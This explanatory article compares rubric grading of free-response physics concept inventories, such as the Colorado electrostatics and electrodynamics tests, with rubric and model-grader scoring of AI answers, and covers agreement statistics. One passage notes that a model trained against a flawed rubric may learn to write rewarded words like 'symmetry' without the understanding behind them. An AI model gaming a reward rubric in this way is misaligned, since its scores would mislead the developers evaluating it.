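# Rubric reliability for free-response items: what validating physics concept inventories implies for grading AI answers

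## Free-response concept inventories and rubric grading of AI answers

A concept inventory is a standardised test of whether people understand the central ideas of a subject. Physics teachers often give one before and after a course, and because the questions are the same everywhere, they can compare their students' progress with that of other classes. Most concept inventories are multiple choice, but some are free response, which means students answer in their own words, symbols or sketches. A grader then scores each answer using a rubric, a set of written rules for which features earn or lose points. Rubric reliability is how consistent the scores are when different people, or the same person on different days, apply those rules to the same answers.

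Physics education researchers have worked on this problem since the late 2000s, mostly on tests for second- and third-year university courses. AI developers now face it too, because they use similar rubrics to score language models' open-ended answers. The following terms apply to both fields. An item is one question, or one part of a question with its own score. A criterion is the smallest part of a rubric that gets a separate judgment, for example "names the right method". A grader is the person or system that applies the rubric, and a model grader is a language model used as a grader.

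### From multiple choice to free response

The best-known inventory is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a test of Newtonian mechanics. Its questions force a choice between the Newtonian answer and commonsense alternatives, such as the belief that heavier objects fall faster (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992, *Force Concept Inventory*). Most professors found the questions trivial until they saw their own students' scores. By 2016 researchers had published FCI results for more than 30,000 students, according to *Resource Letter RBAI-1*, a guide to research-based tests in physics and astronomy (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2016).

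Multiple choice is preferred largely because it is quick to mark, but writing good wrong options requires knowing which mistakes students make. In *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, Halloun and Hestenes (1985) gave successive versions of the FCI's predecessor to more than 1,000 students over three years. The early versions required written answers, and the most common misconceptions in those answers became the wrong options in the final test. The written and multiple-choice versions produced comparable score distributions, so Halloun and Hestenes concluded that both measured the same thing and that multiple choice was more efficient. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar process as the usual one. Researchers collect students' ideas, turn the common wrong ones into options in the students' own wording, test the questions in interviews, have experts check them, and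 revise them before and after giving the test to large numbers of students. Multiple-choice inventories are therefore often developed from free responses, which the developers read once so that instructors using the test later don't have to.

Rebello and Zollman, in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, compared answers to four multiple-choice FCI questions with answers to open-ended equivalents. The percentages correct agreed well, but a significant share of the open-ended answers fell into categories missing from the printed options. *Establishing a physics concept inventory using computer marked free response questions* (2023) raises a related objection, that students pick from a list someone else wrote.

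Test writers have fewer known student mistakes to draw on in upper-level courses. Students arrive with fewer ideas of their own about the potential of a charged sphere than about falling stones, and Madsen and colleagues note that tests at this level draw on experts' ideas instead. Few researchers have studied where advanced students go wrong, and classes are small. For the Colorado group behind several of these tests, however, the deciding reason to use open-ended questions was what faculty wanted to know. Wilcox, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *Development and Uses of Upper-division Conceptual Assessments*, explain that their faculty's goals stressed students' ability to synthesise, generate and justify an answer, and that faculty would value an open-ended test more. Such tests need rubrics that are harder to write. Zwolak and Manogue (2015), in *Assessing student reasoning in upper-division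 electricity and magnetism at Oregon State University*, note that advanced problems allow so many approaches that a rubric can hardly include them all, yet different universities cannot grade consistently without a rigorous one.

### The Colorado Upper-division Electrostatics diagnostic

This work went furthest with the Colorado Upper-division Electrostatics diagnostic (CUE). Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder designed it for the end of a first upper-level course in electricity and magnetism, partly to find out whether their reform of that course had worked. *Tapping into Juniors' Understanding of E&M* (Chasteen and Pollock, 2009) describes a 50-minute, 118-point test with 15 questions on electrostatics and two on magnetostatics. Seven of the 17 questions also serve as a pretest.

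Nine of the 17 questions give students a physical situation and a list of methods from the course, and ask them to choose a method and defend it, with the instruction "DO NOT SOLVE the problem". Half the credit is for the general strategy and half for the reason behind it. Wilcox and colleagues adopted this format because complicated calculations and half-remembered formulas slowed students down. The remaining questions ask for sketches of fields, short answers, or a choice among options, usually with an explanation.

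In two questions about a charged cube, students must find the electric field, in one case at a nearby point on the cube's axis and in the other at a distant point off the axis. For the near point, the right method is direct integration, which adds up the contributions of all the charge. From far away, the cube behaves like a dipole, a positive and a negative charge side by side, so a simple approximation is enough. In *A Research-Based Approach to Assessing Student Learning Issues in Upper-Division Electricity & Magnetism*, Chasteen and Pollock found that 42% of 203 students got full credit on the near point. On the far point, 32% got full credit for their method, while 22% still proposed to integrate. Chasteen and Pollock scored answers and explanations separately, and in every course students were much better at picking the right answer than at justifying it, a gap that a multiple-choice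 score would not have shown.

The Colorado researchers began validation, checking that a test measures what its makers intend, before writing any questions. They interviewed faculty, including some with no background in education research, and met with them every other week to decide what students should be able to do by the end of the course. One goal was to "choose and apply the appropriate problem-solving technique". The researchers then wrote questions based on difficulties that students had shown in interviews and homework help sessions.

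In the general procedure that Wilcox and colleagues set out, expert reviewers first check that the physics is right and that other teachers care about it. Between five and 15 volunteers then work through the test in think-aloud interviews, explaining their reasoning as they go. The interviews reveal questions that students misread, a fault that experts cannot see and that makes a low score reflect the wording, not the physics. The developers then try the test in real classes and change or remove items that are too hard, too easy, or don't distinguish strong students from weak ones. Over successive rounds, the CUE's developers removed seven questions, added two, substantially changed five, and reworded most of the rest.

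By 2009 Chasteen and Pollock had results from 226 students, over four semesters at Colorado and in five courses at four other institutions. Because the test was revised along the way, students had sat three different versions, and comparisons between courses could use only the 88 points that all versions shared. The average on those points was 51%, with course averages from 33% to 74%. In a later set of 21 courses at seven institutions, Wilcox and colleagues report an average of 56.6% for students in reformed courses and 45.7% for students in traditional lectures. They acknowledge that the same learning goals shaped both the test and the reformed teaching, which might amount to teaching to the test, but they respond that faculty elsewhere, including those who lecture traditionally, endorse the goals.

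The rubric went through its own revisions and ended up 11 pages long. Two graders then independently scored 36 exams, and their total scores for each exam were within 10% of each other. Chasteen and Pollock cared that "independent graders will achieve consistent results using the rubric", and did not expect every teacher to like how they allocated points.

### Reliability and validity

That remark distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistent scores remain when something that should not matter changes, such as who does the grading. Validity is how well scores support a particular interpretation, for instance that a higher CUE score means a better grasp of electrostatics.

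Classical test theory, the framework behind most physics inventories, treats every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score T is the average that a respondent would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. The error E is whatever moved this particular score away from that average, perhaps a lenient grader or a bad night's sleep. Nobody ever observes T. But the model assumes that error has no correlation with the true score, so across a group of respondents the two variances add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences:

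reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose the true scores in a class have a standard deviation of 12 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 144 and 16, so reliability is 144/(144 + 16), or 0.90. If the same graders give the same test to a class whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 4, reliability drops to 16/(16 + 16), or 0.50, even though the errors are no larger. Wilcox and colleagues consider this dependence on the population a significant drawback of the classical approach. For the same reason, a grading procedure that easily separates a weak AI system from a strong one may fail to rank two systems of nearly equal ability.

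A "true" score can still misrepresent what a student understands, because T is only the average score under a given test and rubric, even if the rubric is bad. Suppose a careless rubric for the charged cube gave full marks for any explanation containing the word "symmetry". Two graders would agree on every paper, and students who sat the test twice would probably get the same marks both times, so reliability would be close to 1. Yet the rubric would also give full marks to a student who wrote "Gauss's law, by symmetry" about the near point, which is a well-known mistake. Gauss's law relates the field through a closed surface to the charge inside, but it yields the field easily only for a few symmetrical shapes, and the cube is not one of them. In Chasteen and Pollock's data, 13% of students chose Gauss's law.

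Real tests have milder versions of this fault. A machine marks the FCI with practically no grader error, but when Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices, Newtonian answers for non-Newtonian reasons were "fairly common". Hestenes and colleagues therefore advised reading an FCI score, except perhaps a high one, as an upper bound on a student's understanding. A CUE score can instead understate what students understand. Students at Oregon State University averaged 36.6%, against 47.8% at Colorado, and one of the largest gaps was on a question that requires separation of variables, a technique for solving certain equations. Zwolak and Manogue found no sign that the rubric was to blame. Oregon State teaches the technique mainly in quantum mechanics and spends little time on it in electromagnetism. The low score on that question seems to measure something reliably, but it would be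 rash to read it as a general weakness in electrostatics.

### The same procedure with an AI answer

In rubric grading, a grader judges an AI system's answer to a prompt (a question or task) against each criterion in a list. The verdicts add up to a total, usually with heavier weights on the more important criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to educational measurement and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. It lists reproducible evaluation among a rubric's core properties. In physics, reproducibility had to be tested, and the survey itself also discusses how rubrics fail in use.

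Developers can average the totals over many prompts to compare systems, and can also use the totals to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored higher. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a method called Rubrics as Rewards, which takes that number from a rubric specific to each prompt. In training, a flaw in the rubric can change the model's answers as well as distort comparisons, since a model that earns points for the word "symmetry" is likely to end up writing it more often.

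Human experts can grade AI answers, but training requires far more verdicts than they could supply. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes automated graders as increasingly common in both evaluation and training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes the instructions for one model grader, which receives the user's question, the AI's response and a single criterion, and returns "yes", "part" or "no". The grader must ignore style unless the criterion requires otherwise, and give no credit for "partially implied content".

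Graders still have to interpret a rubric's wording. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves open what counts as appropriate. Its proposed remedy is to have a language model translate the criteria into short computer programs, which return the same verdict every time. Much like multiple choice, this removes the grader's inconsistency but leaves validity as a separate problem.

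An invented item shows how similar grading a free-response concept inventory is to grading AI answers. The question is which method most easily gives the electric field near the middle of a very long, straight, evenly charged wire, and why. The answer to be graded is "Gauss's law with a cylinder around the wire, because the wire looks the same from every side." Two human graders and a model grader apply a rubric with three criteria. When the model grader marks a criterion "part", it counts for half.

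| Criterion | Points | Grader A | Grader B | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Gauss's law | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes (3) |
| Chooses a cylinder centred on the wire | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes (1) |
| Explains that the field points straight out and depends only on distance from the wire | 1 | 1 | 0 | part (0.5) |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Grader A thinks "the same from every side" is close enough to meet the third criterion. Grader B objects that the answer never mentions the field's direction and ignores the symmetry along the wire's length. Both readings are defensible, whether a student or a language model wrote the answer. If six in ten trained human graders would agree with A and give the answer a 5, and the rest would give it a 4, its true score across such graders is 4.6, and any single grader's score will be off by 0.4 or 0.6 of a point.

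A more precise third criterion would bring the two graders into agreement. Both would give 5 if it accepted any mention of the wire's symmetry, or 4 if it required the direction of the field. Either version would improve reliability equally, so the rubric's writer has to choose between them by deciding what the question is meant to test. This is why the Colorado group talked to faculty first.

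## How scoring rubrics are written

The two graders of the long-wire answer disagreed because the rubric's author had not settled how complete an explanation had to be. A rubric writer has to settle many such questions in advance and choose how much to leave to the grader's judgment. The Colorado group and its collaborators left different amounts to judgment in their tests of electrostatics, electrodynamics and classical mechanics.

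### Partial credit in the CUE

The CUE's rubric lists common student answers and the points for each. The developers picked out ideas that recurred in classroom trials and agreed on a score for each. Wilcox and colleagues reproduce the rubric for question 7, which asks for the easiest way to find the field of a solid sphere whose charge density depends only on distance from the centre. Choosing Gauss's law earns 3 points. Direct integration, which works but takes longer, earns 1. The other 2 points are for the explanation, and a student must say why Gauss's law suits this sphere, not just how to apply it, to get both. Drawing the correct surface is worth 1 point. A student who chose integration can still earn half a point for a poor account of how to do it, such as writing down Coulomb's law.

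Question 9 is worth 10 points and concerns the electric potential, V, of a charged sphere. Physicists usually set V to zero infinitely far away. Here it is zero at the centre of the sphere, and students choose what it will be far away and explain why. Chasteen and Pollock give three scored answers:

| Student's answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Negative. If V were zero at infinity, it would be positive at the centre, so setting it to zero at the centre makes it negative at infinity. | 10 |
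| Negative. V is zero at the centre, so "it must be negative far away". | 3 |
| A different option. "Potential should always go to zero as the distance goes to infinity." | 0 |

The 10-point answer uses the fact that only differences in potential have physical meaning, so moving the zero point shifts every value by the same amount. The 3-point student chose the same option and knew that V falls with distance, but never correctly defined the potential difference and left a gap in the argument. A student who wrote "V drops as you move outwards, so it ends up below zero" would presumably score between 3 and 10, and the grader would have to decide the exact score.

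Graders need practice to make such decisions consistently. According to Wilcox and colleagues, a new CUE grader spends about five hours scoring 10 to 15 sample exams and comparing the results with established scores. Caballero, Doughty and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Learning Outcomes in Middle-Division Classical Mechanics*, put the training at about eight hours and report that few people outside physics education research wanted to learn. The Colorado group therefore kept grading the test for other universities.

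The same approach failed for the group's quantum mechanics test, the QMAT. Its questions were even more open-ended, with instructions such as "list important qualitative features", and the researchers struggled to write unambiguous scoring criteria. The postdoctoral researcher in charge left before reliability testing was complete, and the group later rebuilt the test as multiple choice.

### All-or-nothing reasoning in CURrENT

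The Colorado UppeR-division ElectrodyNamics Test (CURrENT) covers the following semester's course, in which fields change with time. Baily, Ryan and colleagues wanted instructors to be able to grade it quickly and with little training (*Conceptual Assessment Tool for Advanced Undergraduate Electrodynamics*, 2017). On most questions, students therefore give a short answer that is clearly right or wrong, such as whether a quantity is zero or non-zero, and then explain their reasoning.

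Question 4 shows a long wire that gradually narrows and carries a steady current. Part (a) asks whether the electric field just outside the surface is zero or non-zero. "Non-zero" earns 2 points, and correct reasoning earns 3 more, with no partial credit. The rubric accepts two arguments:

- There is a field inside the wire, and the part of it that runs parallel to the surface cannot change abruptly at the boundary, so there must be a field just outside as well.
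- Charges on the surface of the wire produce a field perpendicular to it.

The rubric also settles some borderline cases. Students don't have to cite Ohm's law or justify the existence of the surface charges. But a student who says that a Gaussian surface would enclose charge, without saying that the charge is on the wire's surface, gets no credit for the reasoning.

Part (b) asks whether the divergence of the current density, ∇·J, is zero inside the wire. Divergence measures whether more current leaves a small region than enters it. The current is steady, so no charge builds up anywhere, and the continuity equation gives

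∇·J = −∂ρ/∂t = 0

where ρ is the charge density. A student can also argue that the current's field lines neither start nor stop inside the wire. The points are again 2 for the answer and 3 for the reasoning.

Since correct reasoning cannot earn credit for a wrong answer, each part can score only 0, 2 or 5. A student with a nearly complete explanation gets 2 points, the same as a student who guessed the answer correctly. This coarse scale removes most small disagreements between graders but makes the remaining ones larger, because two graders who differ over one borderline explanation will be 3 points apart out of 5. It also speeds up grading, so an experienced grader can mark all 47 separately scored elements of the test in about five minutes.

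### Deductions and a second rubric in the CCMI

The Colorado Classical Mechanics/Math Methods Instrument (CCMI) goes further, and has graders look only at the final answer. Doughty and Caballero (2014), in *Rubric Design for Separating the Roles of Open-Ended Assessments*, illustrate this with a particle of mass m that moves along a line between two objects, one at x = 0 and the other at x = 10. The first object attracts the particle with a force proportional to the square of the distance between them, and the second with a force inversely proportional to the distance. The constants are c and k. Students have to write a differential equation for the particle's position, and the correct one is

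m·x″ = −c·x² + k/(10 − x)

where x″ is the acceleration. The grader starts from 4 points and subtracts:

| Error | Deduction |
|---|---|
| The mass is missing | 0.5 |
| The constants c and k are missing | 1 at most |
| A force term has the wrong distance | 1 per term, up to 2 |
| A force term has the wrong sign | 1 per term, up to 2 |
| The answer is anything else, such as a first-order equation or no differential equation | all 4 |

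A student who writes x″ = −c·x² + k/x scores 2.5, having left out the mass and used the wrong distance for the second object. A student who writes both forces correctly but doesn't combine them into a differential equation scores 0, despite understanding the second distance better than the first student. Colorado faculty set the deductions by ranking the errors from most to least serious.

The final answer alone gives little information about where a student went wrong, so Doughty and Caballero wrote a second rubric that awards no points. It pairs evidence in the student's work with a claim about the difficulty that caused it. If both forces contain the same distance x, for example, the student has not distinguished between the two distances. If the forces are right but no equation follows, the difficulty lies in turning forces into a differential equation. Some claims are deliberately vague,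 because a wrong sign might mean that the student misjudged a force's direction or wrote it down incorrectly. This second rubric is for researchers and requires training, whereas instructors can use the grading rubric without training. In an early check, three untrained graders gave the same score to 24 of 25 answers.

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rubric gives too little weight to how students reach their answers, but they consider the gains in "speed, accuracy, and adoption" worth it. Those gains don't come from the rubric alone. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the CCMI and CURrENT also have narrower questions, which produce a smaller range of answers. None of these studies applied all three kinds of rubric to the same question, so it is unclear how much the rubrics and the questions each make grading easier.

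### Revising a rubric against real answers

The developers of all three tests revised their rubrics after trying them on students' work. For CURrENT, two of the authors separately graded five tests, compared scores, and looked for problems with the rubric. They corrected it and repeated the process twice, each time with five new tests. An instructor at another university, who had no training from the authors, then used the rubric to grade 15 of his own students.

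The CCMI's rubric was first based on the reasoning heard in think-aloud interviews. After it was used to score more than 500 students' tests from Colorado and elsewhere, parts of it were reworded and examples of common errors were added.

Some of the CCMI's rules deal with problems that are easy to miss until answers come in. In one question, students see a contour map of potential energy and rank the steepness at six points. The map doesn't make clear whether the slope at point D is exactly zero, so the rubric accepts two rankings. In another question, students find the area of a small patch on a cylinder of radius a, then write an integral for the cylinder's mass. Students who write r instead of a for the radius lose a quarter of a point in the first part. In the second part, the rubric requires graders to check that the area matches the student's earlier answer, which seems intended to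 keep students from losing points twice for the same mistake.

### Weighted yes-or-no criteria in HealthBench

Rubrics for AI answers commonly use yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models respond to health questions, uses criteria of this kind. It contains 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that clinicians, not a language model, wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation.

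Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should contain, and negative points penalise a fault. A model grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score for the conversation is

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a user writes that a blood pressure drug isn't working, and the rubric has these four invented criteria:

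| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 7 | no | 0 |
| Asks whether the user takes the drug every day | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Names a suitable second drug to discuss with a doctor | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Tells the user to double the dose without medical advice | −6 | yes | −6 |

The positive points add up to 16 and the answer earns 3, so its score is 3/16, or 0.19. Without the dangerous advice it would have scored 9/16, or 0.56. An answer that met only the last criterion would score −6/16, or −0.38. A model's overall result is its average score across conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

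This format combines features of the physics rubrics. Each criterion is all or nothing, like the reasoning points in CURrENT, and the negative criteria work like the CCMI's deductions. An answer gets partial credit only by meeting some criteria and missing others. A single CCMI rubric covers nine core questions and was refined on hundreds of students' answers. Revising 5,000 separate rubrics with the same care would take far more effort.

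Mixing positive and negative criteria can also cause errors, since "yes" is sometimes good for the answer and sometimes bad. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found a related problem with a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. They tested it on an invented answer that consisted entirely of requests for more information. Two model graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both marked the criterion as met. Haiku's explanation was correct that the answer should fail, but its verdict was the opposite. A single invented answer is not enough to show how common the error is, but rewording such criteria in positive terms would remove the opportunity for it.

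### Whether finer rubrics are more reliable

A recent physics study appears to support breaking a judgment into smaller ones to make grading more consistent. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) collected 20 handwritten exam answers to a three-part problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. Students had to work out how long the stone was in the air, its velocity on landing, and whether it would land in a nearby pool. Four experienced instructors and GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, graded the answers in two sets of ten.

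The rubric for the first set was holistic and covered six skills, such as recognising constant acceleration. The grader read the whole solution and rated each skill from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 18 points. The rubric for the second set was a checklist, also organised by skill. It gave points for specific steps in each part of the problem, such as finding the vertical component of the stone's initial velocity, for a maximum of 20 points.

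Tang and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a reliability estimate where 1 means perfect agreement. Their ICCs estimate the reliability of the average of all the graders' scores, which is steadier than any one grader's scores.

| Graders and answers | Holistic rubric, first ten answers | Checklist, second ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors, all answers | 0.88 | 0.94 |
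| Instructors, very good or very poor answers | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Instructors, middling answers | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Instructors and GPT-4o, all answers | 0.89 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Instructors and GPT-4o, very good or very poor answers | 0.94 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Instructors and GPT-4o, middling answers | 0.30 | 0.77–0.90 |

The ranges cover four settings of GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Overall agreement was already good with the holistic rubric. Nearly all the apparent improvement was in the middling answers, where graders have to weigh partly correct work.

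But the rubric and the answers changed together, so the second set may simply have been easier to grade. Every instructor gave full marks to three answers in the second set, compared with one in the first. Without the full-mark answers, the average standard deviation between the instructors' scores fell from about 10% of the maximum to about 7%, a much smaller improvement than the jump in ICC from 0.28 to 0.89 suggests. The 0.28 was also calculated from only three answers. If they were of similar quality, even modest disagreement would produce a low ICC, just as reliability falls in a class whose students are all about equally good. One instructor also gave a score of 20 in the first set, which is above that rubric's maximum. It would have been fairer to have the instructors grade the same answers with both rubrics, in a random order.

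The results for individual skills suggest what the checklist may have changed. Under the holistic rubric, a solution earned full marks for identifying physics principles if it "always started with a clear statement" of the principle or equation. The instructors' ICC for this criterion was 0.44. The closest checklist criterion covered particular facts, such as that the vertical acceleration equals g, and its ICC was 0.94. For mathematical work, the ICC rose only from 0.41 to 0.60. One of the checklist entries was "numerical calculations correct?", which doesn't specify how to grade a correct calculation that starts from an earlier mistake.

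A larger study, *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024), found little benefit from finer-grained rubrics. It used exams from 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich. Software converted the handwriting to text, and GPT-4-32k, an older OpenAI model, graded the first problem in three ways, ten times each. The researchers compared its average scores with those of teaching assistants using R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for.

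| How GPT-4-32k graded the problem | R² with teaching assistants |
|---|---|
| 22 rubric criteria | 0.58 |
| Five parts, compared with a sample solution | 0.56 |
| One score for the whole problem, compared with a sample solution | 0.43 |

The fine rubric made grading less dependable, though the totals were no less accurate. GPT-4-32k often skipped criteria or awarded more points than were available, so the researchers had to rerun it. Its totals also varied more between runs. For one student's solution, they ranged from 5.5 to 14.5 out of 15 with the 22 criteria, but only from 10.7 to 14.35 when it graded by part.

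The average total for that solution was about 11.5 with the fine rubric, the same as the teaching assistants gave, but the agreement was partly luck. The assistants gave no credit for two of the balance equations, worth a point each. The model gave them 0.92 and 0.66 points on average, but offset this by scoring lower than the assistants on other criteria. Across all the exams, the model's scores on different criteria tended to rise and fall together, as if it had applied one general impression to every line, so a list of 22 scores can contain less information than it appears to.

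Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest keeping the detailed rubric but applying it to one part of the problem at a time. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of detail, because the model used a rubric in one case and a sample solution in the others. The failed outputs may also be rare with newer models. In Han and Kim's study of five such models, only 27 of 129,770 outputs were unreadable after a retry, although most outputs contained a single score, not 22.

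Later work supports the suggestion to grade a little at a time. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, judge how well AI answers followed instructions. They measured agreement with human experts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders rank the answers the same way and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. When GPT-4o gave one overall rating, τ was 0.54. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions all at once, τ fell to 0.17 because it said "yes" to nearly everything. When it answered each question separately, τ rose to 0.46. Llama's results followed the same pattern.

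Even with separate questions, the split rubric did no better than a single rating. On student essays, splitting the rubric mostly helped for one task, whose overall rubric combined several complicated decisions, but did not consistently help for two tasks with simpler rubrics. Han and Kim's newer graders, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also gained little from it. Rewriting each rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among the models on news summaries and on HealthBench, and barely changed it on a set of conversations. A finer rubric seems to help when it replaces a general impression with something the grader can point to in the answer, but not when it only divides the same impression into more pieces.

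### Examples and wording

Rubrics often include graded sample answers, and the choice of samples can matter more than the number of criteria. Tang and colleagues repeated their second round after giving GPT-4o one sample, a perfect answer with the instructors' scores. Agreement on very good and very poor answers stayed high, but on middling answers the ICC for the instructors and GPT-4o together fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 out of 20, while GPT-4o's average was between 9.25 and 13 without the sample and between 3 and 6 with it. For another student, whom the instructors gave 6.75, the sample raised GPT-4o's average to between 12.5 and 15.75. Tang and colleagues suspect that the perfect answer led GPT-4o to focus on complete correctness rather than partial credit.

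Huynh and colleagues used three samples for each essay task, one good, one average and one poor, along with extra context. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on every essay criterion. On word choice in one task, for example, τ rose from 0.45 to 0.55. Llama's τ on the same criterion fell from 0.55 to 0.51, so a sample set that helps one model grader may not help another.

Rewording a criterion should affect the verdict when it changes the criterion's meaning, but weaker model graders sometimes give the same verdict even when the meaning is reversed. Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers the same, so a grader that judged each answer against the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did so for only 17% of answers from one model and 32% from another. Another language model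 wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. Faulty criteria probably don't explain most of the failures, given how low the rates are, but results from one small model are weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

Han and Kim tested the effect of clarifying unclear criteria. Their five models graded a sample of answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which the models disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. On news summaries, clarifying the disputed criteria raised agreement among the models from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance, while the control edits made almost no difference. Agreement with human experts did not improve. On HealthBench and the conversations, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standard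 Han and Kim had set in advance. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the answers.

The result for summaries resembles the long-wire example, in which either of two clearer criteria would have led the graders to agree. Claude could make a criterion less ambiguous, but it had no information about which reading the human experts intended. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between models to find the unclear criteria, then using a few human scores or the human graders' instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

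## Measuring agreement between graders

The studies of rubric design reported agreement with several statistics, including the ICC, Kendall's τ and Krippendorff's alpha. The same set of scores can show perfect agreement on one of these statistics and no agreement on another, so they are not interchangeable.

### What each statistic measures

Suppose two graders score five answers out of 5, and grader B always gives one point less than grader A:

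| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The common statistics give these results:

| Statistic | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | How far apart the scores are, and how often graders would agree by luck |
| Mean difference (B minus A) | −1 point | Disagreements in opposite directions, which cancel |
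| Mean absolute difference | 1 point | Which grader is stricter |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | How far apart the scores are |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | Which grader is stricter |
| ICC | 0.83 | Whether a low value comes from careless grading or from very similar answers |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | Any steady difference in severity |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both graders. It is easy to understand, but two graders who decided "yes" or "no" by flipping coins would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

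κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders gave each score as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.16 and p_o is 0, so kappa is −0.16/0.84, or −0.19.

Kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger differences a larger penalty, usually the square of the difference:

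κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The graders are always one point apart, so the observed penalty is 1. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives an average penalty of 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

The ICC is the reliability ratio from classical test theory, with differences in severity between graders counted as part of the error:

ICC = var(answers) / (var(answers) + var(graders) + var(leftover error))

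In the example, these variances are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives 2.5/3, or 0.83. Some versions leave out the variance between graders and would give 1 here, so researchers need to report which version they used. They also need to report whether the figure applies to one grader or to the average of several, as in the study by Tang and colleagues.

Rank correlations such as Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ depend only on the order of the scores. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal reasoning, explains that a grader who is always too strict can correlate highly with the human experts and still be far from their marks. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee agreement at the pass mark. If 3 is a pass in the example, A passes three answers and B passes two. *BenGER* therefore reports correlations, the absolute difference and a separate kappa for pass or fail.

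On yes-or-no criteria, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are all equal, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, so reporting all three gives no more evidence than reporting one. Kappa adds a little, because it falls below the correlation when one grader says "yes" more often than the other. In one of their examples, the human marks 50 of 100 criteria as met, the model marks 60, and they agree on 70. Kappa is 0.40 and the correlation is 0.41. Neither figure would change if the model's numbers of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" verdicts were swapped, so readers also need the raw counts to know whether the model is too lenient.

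### Results for the CUE, CURrENT and CCMI

The two CUE graders practised on some of the exams and discussed their scores in detail before Chasteen and Pollock compared their marks on 36 exams. The graders' total scores differed by an average of −1.4 points out of 100, with a standard deviation (SD) of 3.7. The average difference is 2.3 times its standard error (3.7/√36, or 0.6), so one grader was probably slightly stricter.

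Agreement on single questions was much more uneven. Chasteen and Pollock split the longest question into three, which made 19 in all, and rescaled each to 100 points. The SD of the differences ranged from 0 to 28 and averaged 12.3. On all but two questions, the graders were within 20 points of each other for at least three-quarters of the students. Chasteen and Pollock call this "close" agreement, though on a 5-point question it allows a difference of a whole point. They advise caution with a few questions, such as question 16.

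For CURrENT, Baily and colleagues used 90 exams, 47 from Colorado and 43 from a four-year college. One grader was a faculty member in physics education research and the other was a postdoctoral researcher who had never scored the test. They discussed all the responses in 11 of the Colorado exams and then graded the rest separately. Their average totals differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the mean absolute difference was 3 points.

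Kappa for the test's 15 sub-questions ranged from 0.70 to 1. The two parts of the question about the narrowing wire, where reasoning earns full credit or none, had kappas of 0.91 and 0.90. The graders agreed perfectly on three of the short 2-point questions. The lowest values were for visualising vectors and surfaces (0.70), Poynting's theorem on the flow of electromagnetic energy (0.77), and a derivation using Stokes' theorem (0.78).

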